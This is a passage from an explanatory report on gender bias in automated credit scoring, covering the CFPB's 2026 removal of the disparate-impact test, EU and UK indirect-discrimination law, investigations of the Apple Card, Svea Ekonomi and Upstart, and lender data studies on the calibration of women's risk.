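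Disparate impact entered lending law through committee reports and a regulation. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act itself does not mention it, and critics later made that omission their main argument against the test.

### The CFPB's 2026 rule

On 22 April 2026 the CFPB published a final rule removing the effects test from Regulation B (91 Fed. Reg. 21620). A presidential order of April 2025 had told federal agencies to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. Most of the roughly 64,500 comments on the proposed rule opposed it, but the CFPB adopted it unchanged. Since 21 July 2026 Regulation B has stated that the Act does not provide for the effects test.

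The Bureau bases its argument on the wording of the credit statute. In a 2015 housing case, *Inclusive Communities*, the Supreme Court held that a discrimination law covers disparate impact if its text refers to the consequences of actions as well as motives, and if that reading fits the law's purpose. The employment statute prohibits practices that "otherwise adversely affect" a worker's status, and the Fair Housing Act prohibits actions that "otherwise make unavailable" a home. The credit statute only makes it unlawful to "discriminate against any applicant" on the basis of sex and other characteristics. The Bureau concludes that the statute covers only intentional discrimination.

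Opponents reply that the Court used the phrase "on the basis of" when describing disparate impact in *Griggs*, only a few years before Congress used it in the credit statute. They also cite a punitive damages provision that requires courts to consider how far a lender's violation was intentional, which would be odd if every violation had to be intentional. The Bureau answers that intent comes in degrees and includes reckless disregard of the law. Opponents add that Congress rejected bills in 1995 and 1997 that would have limited the Act to intentional discrimination.

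The Bureau's position is hardest to reconcile with another part of the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgage lending. That part makes it unlawful to "discriminate" and doesn't mention effects, yet the Supreme Court held in *Inclusive Communities* that it allows disparate-impact claims. The Bureau responds that the Court barely explained this conclusion, and that the surrounding text supports allowing such claims there. A nearby exemption lets property appraisers consider factors other than race, sex and similar characteristics, which would be unnecessary if that part prohibited only intentional discrimination. The exemptions in the credit statute, such as permission to use age in a statistically sound scoring system, excuse only what would otherwise be disparate treatment. This difference between the two laws doesn't show that "discriminate" must have a narrower meaning in the credit statute.

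Earlier court decisions don't settle whether the credit statute covers disparate impact. By the Bureau's count, two federal appeals courts have found that it does, though the Supreme Court vacated one of those judgments on other grounds. Two more have assumed that it does without deciding. The Bureau considers that none of the four analysed the statute's text closely enough, and the Supreme Court has never ruled on the question.

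Opponents of removing the test told the Bureau that intent is particularly hard to prove when an automated model makes the decision. If nobody at the lender meant to disadvantage women, there may be no intent to prove, even if the gap is large and unnecessary. The Bureau contends that the test discourages useful innovation and could impair the use of AI models to expand access to credit, but it has not quantified these effects. According to GAO, the US Congress's audit office, the Bureau also expects lower compliance costs and less legal exposure for lenders without the test, but lacks the data to estimate either.

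### Lawsuits and the response of the states

Since the Supreme Court's decision in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute, so the CFPB's interpretation doesn't settle what the Act means. Opponents have asked two federal courts to overturn the rule.

The first case began in Washington, D.C., in May 2026. The plaintiffs in the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) include BLDS, a statistical consultancy, and SolasAI, which makes software for finding less discriminatory models. According to *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, by the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, they argue that the rule conflicts with the Act, that the Bureau did not adequately analyse the rule's costs and benefits and skipped required consultation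 with small businesses, and that its acting director had no authority to issue the rule. They did not ask the court to suspend the rule during the case.

On 29 October 2026 the National Urban League, a civil rights organisation, and the Massachusetts Association of Community Development Corporations filed a second suit, in federal court in Massachusetts. NCLC, which represents the plaintiffs with the Legal Defense Fund, announced the case in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026). The plaintiffs also challenge the rule's other two changes, which narrow the ban on discouraging people from applying and restrict loan programmes for disadvantaged groups.

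Other federal agencies have moved in the same direction as the CFPB. Berry (2026) reported on 7 August, in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*, that the Federal Trade Commission has stopped pursuing disparate-impact claims under federal discrimination law. The FTC enforces the credit statute against many non-bank lenders. Private plaintiffs can still sue under the statute, but they would have to convince a judge that the CFPB has misread it. The statute also protects lenders that follow an official CFPB rule in good faith, even if a court later strikes the rule down. Lenders could use this defence for decisions they make while the rule is in force, so a win for the plaintiffs may do less for past borrowers.

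In September 2026, however, the attorneys general of 14 states, including California, New York and Illinois, issued *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*, which the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office published. They maintain that laws against unjustified disparate impact remain enforceable, including when people apply for loans, and that neither the president nor federal agencies can rewrite statutes. The guidance creates no new obligations, but in it the attorneys general warn lenders that their states may still bring cases. In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general had already announced a $2.5 million settlement with the student lender Earnest, whose automated underwriting had allegedly disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants.

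New Jersey has adopted its own disparate-impact rule. The Mortgage Bankers Association, a trade body, has asked a federal court to strike it down, according to Romero's (2026) *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*. The association argues that lenders can comply only by making race-conscious choices, which federal law forbids.

### What still binds a US lender

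The credit statute still prohibits disparate treatment for every kind of credit, so no US lender may refuse a woman, charge her more or give her a lower limit because she is a woman. Under the new commentary, disparate treatment includes using a neutral factor as a proxy for gender if the lender designs or applies it "with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging" a group. For example, a lender would break the law if it scored nurses lower because most nurses are women. It probably would not, at least under the CFPB's reading, if its model scored them lower because of a pattern in its repayment data.

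Regulation B also keeps specific protections that matter to women. Lenders may not assume that a woman will have children and lose income as a result, even if statistics suggest that many do. They must still give reasons for refusals, keep records of applications and follow the rules on when they can require a spouse's signature.

Stricter rules apply to loans that are secured on a home or used to buy or improve one. These loans fall under the Fair Housing Act, which also lists sex as a protected characteristic and, under the Supreme Court's ruling in *Inclusive Communities*, allows disparate-impact claims. The US housing department proposed in January 2026 to repeal its disparate-impact regulation, but NCLC points out that claims remain available under the ruling. For credit cards, car loans and personal loans, customers have to rely mainly on state law. NCLC counts credit discrimination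 statutes in every state except Mississippi, though only some clearly cover disparate impact. New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders that the state's law may cover it.

A US lender that operates nationally thus faces different tests for the same model. If the model leads the lender to refuse too many women without good reason, a borrower may have a claim over a home-equity loan but not a credit card, or over a credit card in one state but not another. An anonymous commenter told the CFPB that banks were therefore unlikely to change their compliance programmes much.

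The CFPB's rule also removes one way for lenders to help women directly. The credit statute lets for-profit lenders run special purpose credit programmes, which lend to groups that would otherwise struggle to get loans. Under the old regulation, a bank could create such a programme for women if it documented the need. The new rule bars for-profit lenders from using sex as a criterion, but it doesn't affect programmes run by non-profit organisations or expressly authorised by law.

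### The European Union and the United Kingdom

EU law calls disparate treatment "direct discrimination", and its term "indirect discrimination" means roughly what US lawyers call disparate impact. Directive 2004/113/EC, on equal treatment of women and men in access to goods and services, covers lending. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral criterion would put one sex at a particular disadvantage, unless the criterion has a legitimate aim and the means of achieving it are "appropriate and necessary".

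This makes the third step of the US test part of the lender's defence. Once a customer has established facts that suggest discrimination, the lender must prove that there was none. In the example of the two-year job requirement, an American challenger would have to propose counting continuous employment instead, whereas a European lender would have to show why it needed the stricter requirement when that alternative was available. The European rule is an important advantage for customers, who rarely have the data to build a rival model.

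The directive originally let member states permit insurers to charge women and men different prices if accurate statistics justified the difference. For example, insurers charged young women less than young men for car insurance. Test-Achats, a Belgian consumer association, challenged the exception, and in 2011 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that its lack of an end date contradicted the directive's aim of equal treatment. From 21 December 2012, insurers had to offer new customers the same prices regardless of sex, even when sex predicted claims.

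Under *Test-Achats*, insurers may still use a factor that correlates with sex if it predicts risk in its own right. The European Commission's guidelines on the judgment give the example of engine size, which insurers can use to price car insurance even though men tend to drive more powerful cars. This test would also be useful for judging inputs to a credit score, but it is hard to apply to a model that combines hundreds of them. Finland's equality tribunal has ruled against a lender, Svea Ekonomi, whose scoring system used gender directly.

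The new Consumer Credit Directive, (EU) 2023/2225, adds a non-discrimination rule specifically for consumer loans. Member states have had to apply the national laws that implement it since 20 November 2026. Article 6 prohibits conditions for obtaining credit that discriminate on any ground listed in Article 21 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, including sex. Lenders may still offer different conditions if objective criteria justify them. The article does not define discrimination or explain how to test a scoring model, so courts will probably draw on the older directive and its case law.

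In Great Britain, section 19 of the Equality Act 2010 sets out a similar test. A female customer must show that a neutral "provision, criterion or practice" puts, or would put, women at a particular disadvantage compared with men, and that it puts her at that disadvantage too. The lender must then show that the practice is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. Predicting repayment is a legitimate aim, so most disputes over credit scoring would depend on whether a less harmful method was available.

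The UK Supreme Court made indirect discrimination claims easier in *Essop v Home Office* (2017). Black and minority ethnic civil servants, and older ones, passed a promotion test at lower rates for reasons nobody could identify. The Court held that they had to show that the test disadvantaged their group, but not why. A woman challenging an opaque scoring model could rely on the same principle. Since January 2024, section 19A of the Equality Act 2010 has also allowed some claims by people outside the disadvantaged group who suffer substantially the same disadvantage. If a lender's treatment of career breaks unlawfully disadvantaged women, a man who had taken time off to raise children might also be able to sue.

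### Using gender to close a gap

The ban on disparate treatment can prevent a lender from correcting a disparity. Suppose equal numbers of women and men have identical credit files, but 8 per cent of the women and 10 per cent of the men will default. A lender that makes one-year loans, recovers nothing after a default and aims for a 5 per cent profit would set these prices:

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
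| True risk of default | 8% | 10% |
| Interest rate without using gender | 15.4% | 15.4% |
| Interest rate using gender | 14.1% | 16.7% |

Lenders that ignore gender charge women 1.3 percentage points too much, but lenders that use it charge a man more than a woman with the same file, which US law treats as disparate treatment. Congress allows lenders to use age in a statistically sound scoring system, within certain limits, but made no such exception for sex. EU law also treats charging women and men different prices as direct discrimination. Both EU and British law permit some positive action to compensate for disadvantage, but this probably would not cover a permanent adjustment to every applicant's score.

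A lender can instead use gender while developing a model and leave it out when scoring applicants. It might test several models on past borrowers and choose the one with the smallest gap between women and men, or train a model with a penalty for such differences, as Medina-Olivares and colleagues did. It is uncertain whether US law allows this, because the lender has still chosen the model partly for its effect on women and men.

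The closest Supreme Court precedent is an employment case, *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). The city of New Haven discarded the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had done much better than Black candidates. The Court ruled that this was disparate treatment, since the city lacked strong evidence that using the results would have exposed it to a disparate-impact claim. But the Court accepted that an employer may consider how to design a fair test before anyone takes it. By analogy, a lender probably faces less legal risk if it compares models before using them than if it changes decisions after seeing who qualified.

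The CFPB argues that fear of disparate-impact claims pushes lenders to balance outcomes between groups, which can mean treating similar people differently. Opponents objected that the CFPB had given no examples of lenders doing this, and that lending differs from university admissions because approving one applicant need not mean rejecting another. Lenders asked the CFPB to confirm that they could still estimate applicants' characteristics to check their own systems for disparities. It declined to add this to the rule, so lenders must decide for themselves how risky such testing is.

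The mortgage bankers make a similar argument against New Jersey's rule, but lenders often have other options. Replacing the two-year job requirement with one based on continuous employment would help women without the lender considering any applicant's gender. The conflict is much harder to avoid in the pricing example, where nothing in the permitted data explains why women default less often. Unless the lender finds a new input that explains the difference, it must either overcharge women or use gender.

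## Investigations of individual lenders

Outsiders have applied these legal and statistical tests to systems that three lenders were using. New York's financial regulator examined the Apple Card after complaints that women received lower credit limits. A Finnish tribunal ruled on a credit score that gave men fewer points, and the US lending platform Upstart let an outside monitor test its model.

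### The Apple Card complaints

Apple and Goldman Sachs launched the Apple Card, a credit card that customers apply for on their iPhones, in August 2019. Goldman Sachs set the credit policy and made the lending decisions. On 7 November, the software entrepreneur David Heinemeier Hansson complained on Twitter that his credit limit was 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns and lived in a community property state, where spouses jointly own most of what they acquire during the marriage. A customer service agent couldn't explain the difference, and the bank wouldn't consider raising new cardholders' limits for six months. Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, replied that his limit was ten times his wife's, although they had no separate accounts or assets. PaymentsJournal quotes his tweet in *Holy Algorithm Apple Card Shines with NY Banking Examiner*.

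Goldman Sachs quickly rejected the accusation, as Crowdfund Insider recalls in *New York State Department of Financial Services Determines Apple, Goldman Sachs Did Not Violate Fair Lending Law* (2021). Within days the bank reviewed both wives' credit files again, raised their limits to match their husbands', and dropped the six-month wait. The increases don't show whether the original limits were unfair, since a bank might raise limits to correct a mistake or to end bad publicity.

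### What New York's regulator found

The New York State Department of Financial Services published its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* in March 2021. Its staff had read several thousand pages of records, interviewed complainants and other witnesses, and analysed data on nearly 400,000 New Yorkers who applied between the card's launch and the first complaints. Hansson and his wife were probably not among them, because they lived in a community property state and New York is not one.

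The Department used regression to look for disparate impact, and concluded that women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar results. It found no violation of fair lending law, no policy of giving women lower limits, and no sign that Goldman Sachs deliberately judged women by a different standard. The bank could explain its decision on every person who had complained to the Department, citing factors such as credit score, income, debts and missed payments.

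Card issuers assess each applicant's own borrowing history, but many complainants believed that couples who share their finances are entitled to the same credit terms. Complainants and their spouses typically had different credit scores. In some couples, only one spouse was named on the mortgage, and in others, one spouse had several cards and a line of credit while the other had a single card. Someone who has always paid off one card has less credit history than someone who has also repaid a mortgage, and may get a lower limit. If husbands more often hold a household's loans in their own names, a model that doesn't consider gender will still tend to give wives less credit.

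The card's design exposed these differences. Many couples share a card by making one spouse an authorised user, who can spend on the account without a separate credit check. The Apple Card did not allow this, so spouses had to apply separately and could compare their results.

The Department was more critical of how Goldman Sachs had dealt with its customers. US law requires lenders to explain refusals but not credit limits, and the bank seemed unprepared for customers who were surprised by its model's decisions. Pressure to launch by a particular date had made this worse. The Department argued, without testing either claim, that transparency about credit terms supports trust and that a quicker review process would have given customers "a greater sense of fair treatment".

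Apple and Goldman Sachs responded with a web page describing the data behind their decisions and a programme that gave some refused applicants steps they could take to qualify. More than 70,000 people had joined the programme by the time of the report, and nearly 5,000 of them had obtained a card. Neither the page nor the programme gave customers a comparison of women's and men's results.

### What the investigation left untested

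The Department's regression could have missed disparate impact because controlling for a credit criterion hides any gap that the criterion itself causes, a problem called included-variable bias. Relman Colfax, the civil rights law firm that monitored Upstart, warns in *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2021) that in a fully automated model such controls can also hide the need to look for a less discriminatory alternative. The firm accepts these controls for judging decisions made by staff.

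The spouses' mortgages show how this could happen. If a card issuer gives higher limits to applicants with a mortgage in their own name, and more men than women have one, a regression that controls for mortgages will not show the resulting gap. The difference in limits might still be justified. To find out, an investigator would have to check how well having a mortgage predicts repayment and whether another measure, such as a record of payments from a joint account, predicts it equally well.

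The Department's report gives no approval rates or average credit limits for women and men, and no regression results. It doesn't explain how the investigators identified applicants' gender, or whether the regression covered credit limits as well as approvals, although the first complaints were about limits. It also doesn't describe any search for a less discriminatory model or any comparison of predicted and actual repayment. The published tests therefore can't rule out that Goldman Sachs's model overestimated women's risk, as Coots and colleagues found with their substitute model for an online lender.

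The Department acknowledged that even lawful credit scores can carry past discrimination into current decisions, and it called for changes to both credit scoring and the law.

### Svea Ekonomi

In July 2015 the finance company Svea Ekonomi refused credit to a man trying to buy building materials online. *Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination*, by the research and advocacy organisation AlgorithmWatch, describes him as a Finnish speaker in his thirties from a sparsely populated part of Finland. When he asked for the reason, the company first replied that it owed him no explanation, then cited a statistical score. Finland's Non-Discrimination Ombudsman investigated for more than a year, failed to reconcile the two sides, and took the case to the National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal.

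The man had no payment defaults in Svea's records or his credit file, and Svea had not asked about his income. His score depended on his gender, first language, age and place of residence. The system calculated the share of people in each group who had poor credit records and awarded points accordingly. Men received fewer points than women because they defaulted more often, and Finnish speakers received fewer than Swedish speakers. Svea would have approved him if he had been a woman or a native Swedish speaker.

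Such a method can misjudge even the average man with a clean record. Suppose 12 per cent of men and 8 per cent of women have a poor credit record. The 12 per cent figure is for all men, including those who have defaulted, but the method uses it to lower the scores of men who never have. Among people with clean records, men might be only slightly riskier than women, or no riskier at all.

On 21 March 2018 the Tribunal found that Svea had discriminated on several grounds at once. It prohibited the practice and set a fine of €100,000, payable only if Svea disobeyed. The company had six months to comply, according to the Finnish news outlet MTV Uutiset. Svea objected that no outside body should define its credit criteria and said it would appeal, but never did.

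The case concerned disparate treatment because gender was an input to the score. *Algorithms in credit scoring*, a summary by Equinet, the European network of equality bodies, describes the ruling as one of "direct multiple discrimination". Men's higher default rate did not change the outcome. *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems* (Sargeant and Magnusson, 2024) explains that the Tribunal relied on the EU's ban on using gender as an actuarial factor, which came from the *Test-Achats* insurance case.

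The Tribunal considered the other inputs separately and found that scoring by first language would in practice separate applicants by ethnicity. It also found that Svea had not shown that living in a certain area indicated anything about a person's ability to repay. Age might be acceptable in assessing young applicants, but not in the way Svea had used it.

The Tribunal agreed that checking creditworthiness was a legitimate aim, but held that this meant looking at the applicant's own credit behaviour, income and assets. It objected to decisions based solely on statistics about other people. All credit scores apply other people's experience to a new applicant, but AlgorithmWatch interprets the ruling as permitting scores that include the applicant's actual credit history.

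Finland's Data Protection Ombudsman later ordered Svea to tell the man how its automated system worked and what part it had played in the decision, according to the European Data Protection Board's *The Data Protection Ombudsman ordered Svea Ekonomi to correct its practices*. Apple Card customers had wanted the same kind of explanation.

### The Upstart monitorship

US banks make personal loans through Upstart's platform, which uses a machine-learning model that considers applicants' education as well as their credit reports. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, argued that this could penalise people who had attended historically Black or Hispanic-serving colleges. Upstart disputed the analysis, but that December it agreed with the Center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, to let Relman Colfax test the model and publish reports.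 Relman Colfax's statistical consultant came from BLDS, which later joined the lawsuit against the CFPB's 2026 rule.

The model estimates how likely an applicant is to default or repay early. Upstart converts these estimates into an interest rate and refuses applicants whose rate would exceed the banks' maximum.

Relman Colfax compared Black, Hispanic, and Asian and Pacific Islander applicants with white applicants, women with men, and people aged 62 or over with younger people. Upstart inferred gender from first names, classifying an applicant only if the probability that the name belonged to one gender was at least 80 per cent. Unlike New York's regulator, the monitor did not control for credit criteria when it measured the gaps. It investigated further only if a gap was statistically significant and large enough to matter in practice. The thresholds for practical importance were an adverse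 impact ratio below 0.90 for approvals, which is stricter than the four-fifths rule, and a standardised mean difference above 0.30 for interest rates.

In the first quarter of 2021, women were less likely than men to be approved, and the model gave them higher predicted risks and interest rates. None of these gaps crossed the monitor's thresholds. Relman Colfax reported in a further instalment under the same title (2022) that women's approval rate was again lower in the first quarter of 2022, but still above the threshold. Only Black applicants had a ratio below 0.90 in either period.

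The public reports omit the actual ratios, and the monitor withheld many of its detailed results to protect Upstart's commercial information. The published result could mean anything from near parity to a noticeable gap. If Upstart approved 50 per cent of men, it approved between 45 and 50 per cent of women. If its interest rates had a standard deviation of 6 percentage points, women could have paid up to 1.8 points more on average without crossing the threshold. On a three-year loan of $9,000, a rate of 21.8 per cent instead of 20 per cent adds about $300 in interest.

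The monitor also checked whether any input was a proxy for gender. It trained two models to predict borrowers' gender from all of Upstart's inputs. Their F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and combine how many people a model identifies with how often it is right, were 0.694 and 0.748, compared with 0.649 for guessing from the proportions of women and men alone. Relman Colfax did not consider this a substantial improvement, and no single input stood out as a predictor of gender. For age, the inputs raised the score from 0.062 to as much as 0.557. The test could not rule out that the lending model combined several harmless-looking inputs into a proxy for gender.

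The monitor did not search for a model that would reduce women's gaps because those gaps stayed within the thresholds. Its rules also allowed slightly worse results for women if another group gained. In one hypothetical case, an alternative model raises the approval ratio for Black applicants from 0.68 to 0.88 but lowers women's from 0.99 to 0.98. A rule against making any group worse off would block this large improvement to avoid a very small loss, so there is a good case for the monitor's approach. But the approach makes women's protection depend heavily on where the monitor sets the threshold.

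### The dispute over a less discriminatory model

Relman Colfax searched for alternatives to Upstart's model that would narrow the approval gap for Black applicants, and reported on two in detail. It measured accuracy with an error score, where lower is better, and estimated the business effects by assuming that the existing model predicted risk correctly.

| Change from Upstart's existing model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
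|---|---|---|
| Error score | 4.8 points worse | 15.3 points worse |
| Loans that applicants accept | 3.7% more | 10.5% more |
| Expected profit for lenders and investors | 3.6% less | 12.2% less |

Model 4 would have brought every tested group's approval ratio to at least 0.90, but the monitor, Relman Colfax, judged the loss of accuracy too large to recommend it. Model 2 predicted default as well as the existing model and performed worse only when early repayment also counted. The monitor would probably have recommended Model 2, but Upstart updated its own model before the analysis was complete, so the monitor instead recommended that Upstart apply the same method to future versions.

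Upstart rejected one part of that method, the standard for deciding when an alternative is accurate enough. Suppose an existing model gets error scores of 90, 95, 100, 105 and 110 on five samples of borrowers, and an alternative gets 93, 98, 103, 108 and 113 on the same samples. Upstart would compare the models sample by sample and find the alternative clearly less accurate, because it is 3 points worse every time. The monitor would first consider how precisely the tests measure the existing model's accuracy. The existing model's average of 100 has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so the alternative's average of 103 falls within the range in which the existing model might well perform.

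Upstart's comparison is better for establishing which model is more accurate on those data, because it tests both models on the same borrowers, but it does not show whether the difference matters to the business. To examine that, the monitor trained two simpler models on older loans. The less discriminatory one was 8.9 points worse on other loans from the same period but only 0.4 points worse on loans from the following quarter. This supports the view that small differences in testing may not last, although the monitor had used some of the later data to choose which inputs to remove.

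Upstart replied that it depends on banks and investors who are highly sensitive to accuracy. In a joint statement on its website, Upstart said the monitor's alternative would unacceptably compromise its models. It also said its own approach could substantially reduce approval gaps, a claim the monitor did not verify. Upstart adopted most of the other recommendations, including a search for alternatives whenever a group's ratio is below 0.90, but planned to use its newer search technique mainly when the ratio is below 0.80.

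In the final report of the series (2024), Relman Colfax conceded that a court might side with Upstart, but warned that lenders would then rarely have to adopt a fairer model. Developers tune the existing model to do as well as possible on a chosen measure of accuracy, so almost any alternative will score slightly worse on it. The same problem would arise in a search for a model that treats women better.

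### Which cases come to light

The Apple Card complaints began when spouses compared their credit limits. Few borrowers can make such a comparison, and a single woman with a low limit can't tell what a man with a similar credit file received. Unlike typical borrowers, most of the people who complained had good access to credit elsewhere, and they wrote to the regulator because the result surprised them. The Finnish case reached the Tribunal because one man challenged a decision to refuse him credit for a purchase. Upstart agreed to be monitored, which lenders with larger gaps might be less willing to do.

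Concerns about race prompted the Upstart monitorship, and the 2025 Massachusetts settlement with the student lender Earnest involved Black, Hispanic and non-citizen applicants and borrowers (Gray, Hall and colleagues, *Disparate Impact Lives*, 2025).

An investigation can establish how a particular system produces a gap and whether a regulator or tribunal considers it unlawful, but cases selected in these ways cannot show how many lenders have the same problem. The Finnish ombudsman, in a statement published by Equinet, believed that other creditors used scores like Svea's, and Svea said that the ruling affected the whole industry, but neither gave a number. A finding about one lender can also quickly become outdated, as happened when Upstart replaced its model before the monitor had finished testing it.

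## What lenders' own records show

With a lender's records, researchers can check whether women repaid as well as the lender expected when it priced their loans. In several countries, women were safer borrowers than their credit scores or interest rates implied. The pattern isn't universal, and researchers disagree about how lenders should respond to it.

### The audit of a US online lender

Coots and colleagues obtained every input to the lender's model, along with monthly repayments on 79,251 three-year loans from 2019. Loans to women earned the lender 9.1 per cent a year and loans to men 8.3 per cent. Women's loans also earned more within each racial group. The average woman borrowed about $9,400 at 19.6 per cent interest, and a rate 0.8 points lower would have saved her about $140 over three years.

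This gap suggests that the lender overcharged women. The researchers considered other explanations, including risk aversion, which leads the lender to seek higher returns on riskier loans. This doesn't explain the gap, because men were the riskier group. The lender lost a larger share of the money it lent to them, and its own target returns were higher for men. Correct pricing would therefore have made men's loans slightly more profitable than women's.

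Another possibility was that men shop around more. If men accept only the cheapest offers, the lender will earn less from them even if it prices every offer correctly. A second set of records, covering 125,345 applications from 2021 to 2023, gives this idea some support, because 15.4 per cent of approved women took up an offer, compared with 13.8 per cent of approved men. The researchers therefore estimated what the lender would have earned if every approved applicant had accepted the loan they first asked for, and found that men's loans would still have been less profitable. This test is less conclusive than the one for risk aversion, because it uses people who took loans to predict the repayments of people who declined them.

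The evidence best supports a third explanation, that the lender's scoring overestimates women's risk. The researchers found this error in their gender-blind substitute for the lender's secret score. The real score probably contains it too, because the lender bases interest rates on its risk estimates, and women defaulted less often than men who were charged the same interest rate. The cause is unclear. Male and female borrowers may differ in ways that a credit file doesn't record, such as whether relatives could help them through a bad month.

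Adding gender and race to the substitute model corrected the error but raised its AUC only from 0.665 to 0.667. The AUC is the chance that the model rates a random defaulter as riskier than a random borrower who repaid. Slightly lowering every woman's estimated risk reverses few of these comparisons, so a lender that judges its models by AUC could easily miss the problem.

In a simulation, adding gender and race to the model raised women's approval rate by about 1.5 percentage points and lowered men's by about 0.5. Men's average interest rate rose by 0.3 percentage points, while women's hardly changed. Even if women had been overcharged before, their average rate may not have fallen because the newly approved women were riskier than the rest and pulled it back up. Because gender and race were added together, these figures do not isolate the effect of gender.

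The audit covers one lender's personal loans, and it tests prices, not refusals.

### Calibration at other lenders

US credit scores show a similar error among subprime borrowers, whom lenders consider high-risk. A study by Zilong Liu and Hongyan Liang of the University of Illinois found that women scored 6 to 8 points lower than men with similar payment histories, debts and length of credit history (described in Bennett, 2025, *New research reveals widespread bias, inefficiency in credit scoring and mortgage lending*). At the same score, women defaulted as often as men or less often.

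Comparing men's and women's repayment at the same score gives stronger evidence than the gap of 6 to 8 points between their scores. A score that ignores gender can produce that gap only if the credit files differed in some way the researchers did not control for, and that difference might be relevant to risk.

For most loan types, the scores were also slightly worse at separating good borrowers from bad among women than among men. Lee and Yang (2024) suggest this may be because women tend to deal less with formal lenders and so have thinner credit histories, which makes their scores less precise.

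*Gender as a Risk Factor* (2025) examined 9,707 consumer loans from a peer-to-peer platform in Lithuania, where individuals lend to one another. Men had 37 per cent higher odds of default than women with the same credit rating, age, education and loan size. If 6 per cent of women with a certain profile defaulted, about 8 per cent of similar men would. Yet gender had no detectable effect on interest rates. Women defaulted less often than men in every income band, although they earned less on average (€801 a month after tax, compared with €994 for men). The study had no data on borrowers' households, so a second income could explain some of the difference in defaults.

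Women are safer borrowers in some datasets but not in others. In the 1,000 German consumer loans that Hurlin and colleagues analysed, 35.2 per cent of the women defaulted, compared with 27.7 per cent of the men. The Lithuanian study cites research that found gender had no significant effect on default on a Chinese platform.

A difference in average default rates also doesn't show which group a model misjudges. The German women were younger, had spent less time in their jobs and were less likely to own a home. A gender-blind model that uses those facts might already predict their higher default rate correctly. FinDev Gateway's guide for lenders, *Gender-Intentional Credit Scoring* (2024), makes the opposite mistake by inferring from women's lower average risk that lenders must be holding them to a higher standard. Because of inframarginality, average risk can differ between groups even when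 lenders hold both to the same standard.

### What happens when a lender removes gender

In *Antidiscrimination Laws, Artificial Intelligence, and Gender Bias*, Kelley, Ovchinnikov and colleagues (2022) simulated how different laws would affect the same borrowers. They used public data on more than 300,000 customers of Home Credit, an international consumer lender, to train models under three sets of rules for non-mortgage loans.

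| Example | May the lender collect gender? | May the model use it to decide on applicants? |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Yes | Yes |
| European Union | Yes | No |
| United States | No | No |

In INSEAD Knowledge's *How Anti-Discriminatory Measures Can Worsen AI Bias*, Ovchinnikov reports that withholding gender made discrimination nearly 2.8 times as large and reduced profit by about 0.25 per cent. Smith School of Business' *AI Bias* reports that, in one simulation, letting models use gender cut women's refusal rate by 30 to 50 per cent and left men's unchanged. A lender that had refused 20 of every 100 women would then refuse 10 to 14.

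Ovchinnikov explains the result with an example. Suppose a woman with three years of work experience is as safe a borrower as a man with five, and both should get a loan, but a man with three years should not get one. A gender-blind model has to treat everyone with three years alike. If most past borrowers were men, it learns that three years is too little and rejects the women as well.

In machine learning, removing gender can also cause a model to lose other useful inputs, because the training software selects which inputs to keep. Suppose frequent job changes predict default among men but not among women. Software that has access to gender can keep job changes as a useful input for men. If gender is removed, job changes may predict default too weakly across all borrowers to be kept, and the model then uses neither input.

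The figure of 2.8 is hard to interpret. The researchers compared the proportions of approved women and approved men who would repay, and these can differ even when a lender applies the same standard to everyone. A multiple also doesn't show the size of the gap, since a rise from 0.5 to 1.4 percentage points and a rise from 5 to 14 points are both 2.8-fold. The refusal rates are more informative, although the simulation covers only people who had already obtained loans.

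The fall in refusals and the 1.5-point rise in approvals at the US online lender are measured on different scales, so the gap between them may not be as large as it looks. A 1.5-point rise in approvals cuts refusals by 15 per cent at a lender that refuses one woman in ten, but by only 3 per cent at one that refuses half. The borrowers and models also differed, so neither result can be used to predict what another lender would find.

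Andreeva and Matuszyk (2019), in *The law of equal opportunities or unintended consequences?*, studied car loans that a bank made in Europe between 2003 and 2009. Among the borrowers, 1.3 per cent of women and 1.8 per cent of men missed two monthly payments in a row. Dropping gender from the scoring model reduced women's acceptance rate relative to men's. It left the model's accuracy virtually unchanged, so the bank would have had little commercial reason to prefer either version.

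The researchers then also removed the inputs associated with gender, and the predictions became significantly less accurate because those inputs contained information about risk that the bank could not easily replace.

### Separate models for women and men

Some lenders are free to go further and build a separate model for each gender. Chioda, Gertler and colleagues tested this in *FinTech Lending to Borrowers with No Credit History* (2024), using data on 123,042 cardholders of RappiCard, a Mexican credit-card company part-owned by a delivery app. None of the cardholders had a conventional credit score when they applied. The models predicted default from information such as the type of phone an applicant used and what they had ordered through the delivery app. The researchers assumed the company would approve anyone with a predicted default risk of up to 20 per cent.

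| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Approved by both the shared and the separate models | 52.0% | 52.0% |
| Approved only by the shared model | 2.2% | 2.8% |
| Approved only by the separate models | 5.7% | 2.6% |
| Refused by both | 40.2% | 42.6% |

Switching to separate models would raise women's approval rate from 54.2 to 57.7 per cent and leave men's almost the same. About one in eight women refused under the shared model would get a card.

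The shared model already used gender as an input, so these results show that a model can include gender and still fail to capture ways in which the same behaviour means different things for women and men. They do not show what a gender-blind lender would gain by adding gender.

It is less certain that the separate models were better at identifying women who were likely to repay. The AUC among women fell slightly, from 0.744 to 0.740, and the default rate across all approved cards rose from 9.8 to 10.2 per cent. The researchers consider these changes negligible, but they would also be expected if some of the extra approvals went to women close to the 20 per cent limit whose risk the shared model had estimated about right. The data include only people who had passed RappiCard's earlier, simpler rules. The company planned to lend to a random sample of applicants whom the new model would refuse,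 which would show whether it was refusing the right people.

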